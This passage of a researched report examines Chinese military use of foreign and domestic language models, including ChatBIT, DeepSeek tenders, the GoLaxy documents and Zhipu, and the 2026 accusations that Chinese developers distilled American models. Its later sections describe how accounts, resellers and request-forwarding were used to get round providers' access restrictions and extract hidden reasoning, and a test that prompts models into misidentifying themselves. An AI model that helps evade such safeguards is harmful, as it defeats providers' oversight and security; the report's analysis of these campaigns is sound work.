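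None of these steps sends anything to Meta. Unlike GPT-3.5 or Claude, Llama works without an account or an internet connection, so Meta cannot see the questions or cut off the user. If Meta stopped offering the download, existing copies would keep working. Nover points out in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that developers of open models cannot build in the "kill switch" that a vetoed California bill would have required.

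Downloading a model also gives the user more than distilling one. A student model learns only what appears in its teacher's answers, while a copy of Llama has everything that Meta's training put into it. But users can download only the models that developers release, and in America these have usually been weaker than the best closed ones.

### Meta's licence and its reply

ChatBIT would violate Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covers the original model, allows only non-commercial research and rules out "military purposes" and surveillance. The same restrictions apply to data that the model produces, so distilling Llama for a military project would break them too. ChatBIT would also violate Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which Reuters quoted and which bans "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

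The licence is hard to enforce. Meta at first gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but someone posted a copy online within about two weeks. The ChatBIT team could have used such a copy without contacting Meta. The licence binds anyone who uses the model and ends automatically on any breach. Disputes go to courts in San Mateo County, California, whose rulings would not remove the model from computers in Beijing.

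Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". According to Nover, Meta also called the role of a "single, and outdated" American model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Meta said it had acted against the developers but did not say how.

On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Deccan Herald described this as an exception to the acceptable use policy and reported that Meta would extend it to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. AIhub (2024) objected that the decision seemed to contradict Meta's own rules. Meta had almost certainly begun arranging it before the Reuters report, because Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, listed 14 partner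 companies and described work already under way in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024). Scale AI, for example, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

In September 2025 Meta extended the offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) says governments can download Llama, fine-tune it on their own secret data and run it on classified systems. Llama offers the PLA the same advantages. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) still bans military use by anyone the offer doesn't cover. In practice such a ban restrains organisations that Meta could sue or that care about its permission, such as Lockheed Martin, much more than it restrains the Academy of Military Sciences.

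### Other Chinese military uses of foreign models

ChatBIT was one of several projects using Llama. Cheung describes research at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, on jamming enemy radar. Llama 2 chose the overall settings, and a second system adjusted them from moment to moment. In a simulation, this raised the reward score, which rates the system's decisions, by about 25–31%. The simulation doesn't show how well the system would jam a real radar. Researchers at Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Cheung describes Llama in a heading as "deployed" for electronic warfare and predictive policing, but the text beneath it covers only studies and a simulation.

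*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), written for the security firm Recorded Future, is the most systematic survey of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence. It covers PLA newspapers, research papers, patents and purchasing records. Haver states conclusions using the US intelligence community's probability scale, on which "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%.

Haver judges it very likely that intelligence tools use both foreign and Chinese models, but only likely that the PLA and the arms industry have bought generative AI for intelligence work and now favour models fine-tuned for it. Haver considers it unclear how widely the PLA will use such tools and how well they will work. Haver did not test the developers' technical claims and warns that people who build or sell these systems have reason to exaggerate.

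Five of the patent applications in the study show the mix of models:

| Filed | Applicant | Proposed use | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Academy of Military Sciences, War Research Institute | Extracting records of events from online text | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| September 2024 | Academy of Military Sciences, Systems Engineering Institute | Summarising public information | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Llama, three Google DeepMind models and several Chinese ones |
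| October 2024 | National University of Defence Technology | Processing satellite images | Llama 2 and Code Llama |
| October 2024 | Norinco's Ordnance Science and Research Academy | Supporting every stage of intelligence work | ChatGLM (Chinese) |
| December 2024 | Academy of Military Sciences, information research centre | Writing Chinese news briefs from English websites | Llama, BLOOM and three Chinese models |

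The September application is the most relevant to the Reuters findings of July 2026, because its title refers to distillation and it pairs large models with small ones. But a model's name in a patent application is weak evidence that the applicant used it, since applicants often list many examples to broaden their claims. The three DeepMind models it names, Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, were never available to the public, so the institute is very unlikely to have used them. ChatGPT and Claude may also be only examples.

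Some of the purchasing evidence is ambiguous too. In August 2024 a research institute of the state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation asked for a tool that would work through an "OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the institute was likely seeking OpenAI's technology. But many developers, including Chinese ones, have copied the format of OpenAI's API so that customers can switch easily, and the institute may only have wanted a tool that accepted that format.

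The records also show military developers using Chinese models alongside Llama. Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's two military authors, is the first-listed inventor on the December 2024 application, which names ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan as well as Llama. DataExa, a company that supplies the PLA, listed Llama among the models on its development platform in 2023, but its chatbot for intelligence analysts ran on ChatGLM. In a 2024 patent application, the company proposed fine-tuning Qwen. Haver judges that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models soon after their release around the start of 2025.

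### The argument over open release

Cheung calls licence terms like Meta's "paper tigers" and argues that releasing a model on trust cannot work when the PLA ignores the conditions. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes open release as a significant security risk because users can adapt a model for military purposes its developer forbade. Haver notes that export controls are hard to apply to models that anyone can download, but that closed models can also be misused.

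Others doubt that withholding models would achieve much. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters he saw no way to shut China out, because its best scientists work so closely with America's. A commentary in Just Security argues that open-source software gave America much of its lead in technology, and that open-weight AI will bring similar benefits by letting researchers and companies share the cost of development. Clegg argues that the world will settle on an open standard for AI whatever Washington does, and that the US is better off if that standard is American.

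Meta's two main arguments are hard to reconcile. It dismissed Llama's value to the Chinese military in the same week that it promoted the model for US military use. Both arguments can be true if the PLA had only an old, small version, but newer versions were just as easy to download. If Llama can help Lockheed Martin write code and analyse data, it can help a Chinese arms manufacturer do the same.

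How much Llama helped the Chinese researchers depends on what they would have used instead. When Meta released Llama in February 2023, China had few comparable open models. By June 2024, when the ChatBIT paper appeared, it had several good ones, so losing access to Llama then would have hindered the team little. But Llama had helped produce those alternatives. DeepSeek, for instance, wrote in January 2024 that the design of its first general language model largely followed Llama's. Llama's early release may therefore have helped Chinese military AI more through the civilian models it influenced than through ChatBIT.

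### After the rise of Chinese open-weight models

Since 2025 it has become much harder to argue that American open models give China something it lacks. The Japan Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek's open alternative to Llama was putting Meta's strategy under pressure. That July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). Meanwhile, the South China Morning Post reported that the Chinese companies Alibaba and Zhipu were releasing open models in quick succession. A Chinese military laboratory could now choose a strong model that worked well in Chinese and had no American licence.

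Supporters of open release now cite Chinese competition as a reason for it. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that restricting access to foreign open models would not work and that American ones should become the best in the world (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*). On this view, closing American models would do little to slow the PLA and would leave developers elsewhere to build on Chinese ones.

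In October, after the essay, Meta released a model about 63 times the size of the one behind ChatBIT. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time, and promotes it for use on Apple desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explains that the release came with support for fine-tuning. If a Chinese military laboratory adapts this model soon, Meta will not be able to dismiss it as outdated, as it did with the version of Llama behind ChatBIT.

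*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta still keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder closed for security and performance reasons. The security case for such limits depends on how American models compare with Chinese ones. If an American open-weight model moved well ahead, the PLA would again benefit from downloading it.

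## DeepSeek and Zhipu: Chinese commercial models in military use

The Chinese model that military buyers named most often in 2025 came from DeepSeek, then a two-year-old company in Hangzhou. In late October, Reuters reported seeing a dozen tenders (invitations to bid for a contract) in which PLA bodies indicated they would use DeepSeek's models. Only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of such documents over about six months. Cheung, who later wrote the Jamestown report on distillation, gave Reuters these findings before publication, so the two counts are not independent. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders.

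Even dozens of notices would be a small share of the total. The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 a day, and at that rate it would post more than four million in six months. The notices show which model a buyer had in mind, but not whether anyone delivered a working system.

Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts, according to Cheung and Lau. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker in northern China that also supplies AI hardware to the state-owned space company CASC. Such contractors don't need DeepSeek's help, because its models are open-weight and its licence allows anyone to build them into a product.

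### A vehicle, a battle planner and a drone swarm

In February 2025 the arms manufacturer Norinco unveiled the P60, a combat-support vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Reuters describes it as powered by DeepSeek. But DeepSeek had released R1, the model that made it famous, only on 20 January, so Norinco probably added a DeepSeek model to a vehicle it had already designed. A large language model is too slow for steering, which needs corrections many times a second. The DeepSeek model may interpret orders or help plan routes while other software drives.

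In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University, a civilian university with a history of work for the arms industry, reported that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They said human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and both figures look odd. The planners would spend only about 17 seconds on each scenario. The system would spend about five thousandths of a second, so if DeepSeek wrote even 50 tokens per scenario, it would have to produce more than 10,000 tokens a second. A large group of servers could do that, but it is more likely that ordinary simulation software ran the scenarios and DeepSeek helped to set them up or summarise the results.

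Beihang University, a civilian university in Beijing known for military aviation research, applied for a patent in 2025 on using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions. The swarm would target "low, slow, small" threats, a military term for drones and light aircraft. Reuters does not explain what DeepSeek would decide. One obvious task is choosing which drone pursues which intruder. Ten drones can be assigned to six intruders in about 60 million ways, but conventional software already handles such problems quickly. A language model might be more useful for setting priorities, for example by working out from a commander's written order which intruders matter most.

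The patent application does not show that Beihang built the swarm. Reuters warns that patents don't necessarily describe working technology, and it could not establish whether all the products in its documents exist. DeepSeek, Norinco and China's defence ministry did not answer its questions.

### Huawei chips and Nvidia chips

Shanxi 100 Trust builds its computers mainly around Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. Cheung told Reuters that the PLA had turned more often in 2025 to contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm the trend, but it found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips.

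Patent applications from military-linked researchers still mention American chips more often than Chinese ones. Reuters looked at two years of filings by the PLA's National University of Defence Technology and the "Seven Sons", a group of civilian universities with a long record of defence research. It found 35 applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 AI-related ones that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. In June 2025 the Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent application for a target detection system trained on A100s. The United States had banned exports of that chip to China in September 2022, but Reuters could not tell whether the researchers had acquired theirs before then. Nvidia replied that small quantities of old, second-hand chips enable nothing new, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military uses.

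Both kinds of hardware can contribute to the same system. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model it built R1 from, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The PLA can then run the finished model on Huawei chips. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) give this as one reason looser American export controls would help the PLA.

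### What Chinese military researchers think of DeepSeek

Some of the praise for DeepSeek in Chinese military research is hard to credit. According to Cheung and Lau, researchers at the National University of Defence Technology wrote that DeepSeek's design uses about 40% less energy in training than systems of GPT-4's class, with equal accuracy. Researchers wrote in another Chinese paper that DeepSeek is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and can therefore run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or the energy used to train it, so the researchers had no official figures for comparison. DeepSeek's R1 model has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Just holding them would take 11 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which have 64 gigabytes of memory each. DeepSeek also offers much smaller versions of R1, and a drone could carry the smallest of these, but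 they reason less well.

Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defence Academy are more sceptical. According to Cheung and Lau, they consider R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and prefer the "more compact" V3, but warn that V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes proposes over-aggressive target assignments. V3 and R1 are in fact the same size. The mistake may be the academy's or Cheung and Lau's, but it suggests that whoever made it had not tried to install the models.

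Defence research institutes have also found that DeepSeek's response times vary, that its results are hard to reproduce on an overloaded network, and that many tests use too few examples. Some analysts worry that open-source components could expose code or let an enemy manipulate the system. These objections matter less for office work than for weapons, and the reported uses are closer to office work. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that the institute's team was using DeepSeek for research. Chinese police use it mostly to draft documents.

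The best evidence that the PLA regularly uses DeepSeek also comes from non-combat roles. In March 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington discussed its reported use in non-combat duties (FDD, 2025). The same month, the South China Morning Post reported that the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command had authorised "R1-70B", a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, to suggest treatments to doctors. The hospital said it would keep all data on its own servers.

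### Procurement records from 2023 to 2026

Military interest in DeepSeek began before R1. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and report that the PLA asked for DeepSeek's models in some of them. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting and expected some projects to fail. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, and they could not tell which projects had produced something the PLA adopted. Outsiders cannot easily check their reading because the documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual ones.

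Sam Bresnick, one of the three, drew a bolder conclusion in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026. In CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), Bresnick discusses three years of procurement requests and argues that "the PLA is delivering", but the example that follows is of drone swarms that the PLA is still developing. The article names no Chinese language model. Bresnick also points out that military AI needs data that isn't on the internet, such as classified images of weapons and the signals of enemy radars, and that the PLA lacks much of it; downloading DeepSeek would not provide this data.

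The most specific recent notices appear in a joint report that the Republican chairmen of two House committees released on 20 November 2026. As the press release for the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) explains, the investigation was mainly about Chinese models in American companies' products. The Indian news agency IANS describes five of the military notices in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026):

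| Date of notice | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Use on a military office network, with local adaptation |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents on a network without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Writing and checking medical records, supporting clinical decisions |
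| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems |

(IANS gives no year for the last three, but the context implies 2026.)

The May notice was only a request for comments, which comes before a tender. The cyber range comes closest to combat, because the PLA wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" there. That could mean training people to attack, or to defend against an AI attacker. The committees identified no live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek.

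### Unit 61716 and the GoLaxy documents

*Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes PLA Unit 61716 as working with a Chinese firm on a DeepSeek-powered system. The unit, also known as the 311 Base, is in Fuzhou, across the strait from Taiwan, and is responsible for psychological warfare against the island.

CNAS does not name the firm. Its source appears to be an August 2025 article in The New York Times about GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The article was based on 399 pages of leaked company documents, in which GoLaxy claims it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government. Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, received a link to the documents in April 2025, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein and Benson have since made them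 public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

The claim about Unit 61716 seems to combine two findings. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found the unit in a list of GoLaxy's active clients on page 379, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Goldstein has said that GoLaxy uses DeepSeek, according to SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign*. Together, these findings make it plausible that the unit had access to a system that used DeepSeek. But GoLaxy had several products, and the client list doesn't show which one the unit used or when.

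GoLaxy's propaganda system, GoPro, follows political news and opinion, identifies people worth influencing, writes material for particular audiences, and posts it through hundreds of fake accounts. DeepSeek would be most useful for writing the material. One project required at least 100 invented personas who could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and English.

Much of GoLaxy's work is older than DeepSeek. Its dashboard for American elections covers the Congress whose term ended in January 2023, before DeepSeek was founded, so GoLaxy must have added DeepSeek to an existing design. GoLaxy says its bottleneck is creating large numbers of convincing accounts that social media companies don't detect. This takes phone numbers, separate devices and patience, so a better language model would help with only part of the problem.

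### Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force

Zhipu, a Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models. Military suppliers such as DataExa were using them before DeepSeek became popular, and Haver considers it very likely that Chinese military intelligence uses them too. Neither use requires Zhipu's cooperation.

In an annex to their report, the House committees write that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They understand the bureau's work to include intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, this phrase usually means that information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for a firmer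 judgement.

IANS reports that the committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The annex is very short, since the next one begins on the same page. The committees had classified briefings and wrote a separate classified annex, so they may have evidence they cannot publish. For now, outsiders can't check who the visitors were or how the committees learned of them.

A cyber unit had good reason to be interested in Zhipu. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack programs without human help, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The bureau could have downloaded that model once Zhipu released it, so a visit would have been more useful for seeing unreleased models or getting help with fine-tuning. The visit could also have been a sales meeting or a security inspection.

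Four of Zhipu's founders worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the German site Dr. Web (Seyfferth, 2026). The funding shows a past connection between the founders and the institute, but it doesn't show that Zhipu now works for the military.

### Military-civil fusion

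The Chinese government encourages such connections through military-civil fusion, its policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s. Probasco and colleagues write that China's large defence companies have struggled to develop AI, so the PLA increasingly looks to commercial suppliers. Bresnick says the government offers subsidies and tax incentives to companies that adapt civilian products for defence.

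DataExa sells software to China's central bank and to the phone company China Mobile. According to chinatechnosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, the company's customers also include the PLA's ground forces and a commission under the Central Military Commission. In March 2026, DataExa launched MilClaw, a military version of the AI agent OpenClaw.

It is much less clear that military-civil fusion makes every Chinese company's model a military asset. American officials often come close to saying that it does. The State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided, and will likely continue to provide, support" to Chinese military and intelligence operations. Cheung and Lau think PLA use of DeepSeek was only a matter of time under the policy. The strongest support for this position is China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which, as CNAS notes, requires all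 organisations to cooperate with the security services. A company could hardly refuse if the services asked for an unreleased model or user data.

But the power to demand help doesn't show that a company has given any. The public tenders show the PLA paying contractors to install DeepSeek's models, which they can do without DeepSeek's consent or knowledge. American companies use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb told the House investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on US servers and has neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. If military use alone made a developer a military supplier, Meta would be a PLA supplier because of ChatBIT.

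To show that DeepSeek is "willingly" helping China's military, the State Department would need evidence of more than military use, such as a contract, custom training or early access. The Reuters article contains no such evidence. The visits to Zhipu are closer to that kind of evidence, if the committees are right about them.

### The indirect route from American models

American companies may have contributed to these systems even if no PLA unit had an account with them. If DeepSeek or Zhipu trained a model partly on answers from GPT or Claude, a military contractor that downloads it benefits from American work. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, others can distil from that developer. The PLA could then benefit even from a model whose developer had never used an American service.

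The argument holds only if the Chinese developers trained on American outputs, their models improved as a result, and the military uses those models. The tenders and patent applications show military demand, and the hospital's announcement shows some use, but none of them contain evidence about how DeepSeek or Zhipu trained their models. The training part of the argument depends on what American companies and officials have found about the developers' methods.

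The size of the benefit is especially hard to establish. A researcher would have to train the same model twice, once with the American answers and once without them. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in subjects such as programming, which may be easier to distil, but their developers may also have concentrated on programming because customers pay for it. Even if the benefit is real, the PLA might only have gained time, since DeepSeek might have reached the same level on its own months later.

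In one case the American contribution is documented, though it did not come from distilling an American model. DeepSeek made the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from the full R1. It released no other version of R1 in that size, so the PLA hospital was almost certainly installing a modified American model. A military buyer who asks for a small version of R1 may get a modified version of Llama, even though Chinese officials promote DeepSeek as a way to achieve "algorithmic sovereignty", or independence from Western AI.

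## Chinese AI companies accused of distilling US models on a large scale

American companies hold most of the evidence on whether DeepSeek, Zhipu and their rivals trained on the outputs of American models. A finished model contains no list of its training data, but the owner of a closed model can record every request, the account that sent it and how the customer paid. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used such records to accuse several Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation.

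### What the American companies reported

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on 23 February. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (the Beijing company behind the Kimi models) used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its reply.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, mainly on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million on a wider range of tasks, including data analysis and operating a computer. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000. It had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade other answers against a list of criteria, and produce politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these versions to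 train its own models to avoid such subjects.

Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The companies used resellers to hide their activity. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers.

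OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. As Just Security recounts, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's chain of thought but, according to CNAS, did not explicitly name those responsible.

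Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
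| Zhipu | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one from each account every 100 seconds. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That period overlaps with the later one, so the two figures should not be added.

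At its July rate, DeepSeek's traffic would have matched its February total in about four hours. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the newer counts also include a different kind of exchange. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and saved at least some of them for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Each forwarded request gave Moonshot an answer to sell as well as a possible training example, so the totals are larger than the amount of training data produced.

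One request forwarded to Claude came from a user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the PLA. The user had asked what appeared to be Kimi to judge whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. The material came from hundreds of street cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities. Anthropic's account implies that the user did not know the data was going to an American company.

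### How strong the evidence is

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic has published its conclusions and some of its reasoning but not the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies, and it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls, which it has long supported. Still, the accusations are specific enough that errors would embarrass Anthropic, and it says other companies saw the same actors on their systems.

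OpenAI's later public evidence is more limited. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models, beginning in the first week of July. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

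The US government has endorsed the general accusation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and another Chinese developer, StepFun, of extracting billions of tokens from US models since 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They may have their own intelligence, but they may also have relied on the American companies' findings, so their advisory may not be independent confirmation.

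Beijing denies the accusations. After a White House memo in April described industrial-scale distillation by mainly Chinese organisations, China's embassy in Washington called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the embassy also said China "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. These general denials do not address the accounts that Anthropic says it traced to particular companies.

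### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

In July, the White House made the most specific accusation about a finished model. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights on the 27th. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that, in tests by the evaluation company Arena, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's leading model until June, while costing 40% less.

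Six days after the release, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". In the same statement, quoted in Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, he said Moonshot had built an internal system for switching between ways of reaching American models. Kratsios did not publish the information. Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop. It had already said that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

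Moonshot would have had little time to use Fable's answers in training K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it three days later on the US government's orders. Fable returned on 1 July, according to a Lawfare analysis from October. The public could use it for only about 18 days before K3 appeared. Moonshot could have collected answers in that time and used them in the last stage of training, since MiniMax had needed only a day to switch to a new Claude model. But a large model acquires most of its knowledge over a much longer period, and Fable can hardly have contributed to that part of K3's training.

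Anthropic's September report supports a weaker version of the accusation. It describes Moonshot collecting Claude's answers between May and July, when K3 was probably in training, but says the vast majority of the forwarded requests went to Opus. The report's only case involving Fable is about Zhipu, which tried to copy the model's cyber abilities and gave up. Kratsios may have had information that Anthropic left out. On the public evidence, Moonshot probably distilled Claude while developing K3, but whether it distilled Fable is much less certain.

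K3 outperforming Fable in one kind of programming is not evidence against distillation. A student model can outperform its teacher on a narrow task, as the Xidian researchers' small model did on puzzles about swapped balls. A developer can also combine the outputs of several teachers with its own training.

According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the White House could still consider distilling only Opus to be theft, because it objects to any large-scale distillation that relies on fraudulent accounts, evasive access or breaches of a company's terms.

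### From exchanges to tokens

CNAS uses token counts to argue that the campaigns reported in February were large enough to matter. It cites Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That works out to about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or very roughly 7,000 to 19,000 English words.

This is far longer than an ordinary chatbot reply, but it is plausible for programming work. A model that works through a task in steps usually receives the whole history again at each step. If each of ten steps adds 1,000 tokens, the exchanges grow from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens and total 55,000. Only 10,000 of those tokens are distinct, and some of them are the customer's own instructions and files. If Lambert's estimate counts repeated text, a student model could learn from much less text than the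 estimate suggests.

For comparison, the research group Epoch AI, cited by CNAS, estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of R1. DeepSeek reported about 800,000 examples for this stage, so the estimate implies an average of about 8,000 tokens per example. Lambert's total is 23 to 63 times Epoch AI's estimate.

CNAS writes that the volume would exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. An equal share would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. The actual shares were also very unequal. If every exchange had the same average length, the companies' totals would be:

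| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |

DeepSeek, whose data CNAS uses for comparison, therefore collected less data from Claude than it had used to fine-tune R1. This calculation covers only what Anthropic had detected by February and excludes anything DeepSeek took from OpenAI. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in July would change the result completely.

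Fine-tuning is also only a small part of training. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model R1 is built on, on 14.8 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning. Even 400 billion tokens would be less than 3% of that. But a worked solution to a hard programming problem can teach a model more than the same amount of ordinary web text, and the Shanghai Jiao Tong team needed only 10,750 examples.

Token counts are an even poorer measure of the value of grading, one of the things DeepSeek asked Claude to do. In reinforcement learning, a student model tries a problem many times, and training makes the attempts with high grades more likely. The grader may return only a number. If Claude gives eight attempts at a program grades of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7 and 9 out of ten, the student learns to favour the approach in the last two. The eight grades use only a few tokens, but they can be valuable when no simple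 test shows which program is best.

### Testing a model for signs of its teacher

Researchers have also looked for signs of distillation in the finished models, which can be done without an American company's records. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed two tests. Several members of the team work at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen, and others at Peking University.

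Their identity test checks whether a model can be led to claim that it is a different one. The researchers wrote 25 questions, such as which company developed the model, and translated them to make 50. They placed these inside prompts meant to disturb the model's usual answer, and a program kept varying the prompts that worked. GPT-4o mini then compared each reply with the facts. The strict score is the share of attempts in which the model falsely identified itself as another known model or named another developer:

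| Model | Developer | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before assistant training | Meta | 28.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 25% |
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, before assistant training | Alibaba | 21.1% |
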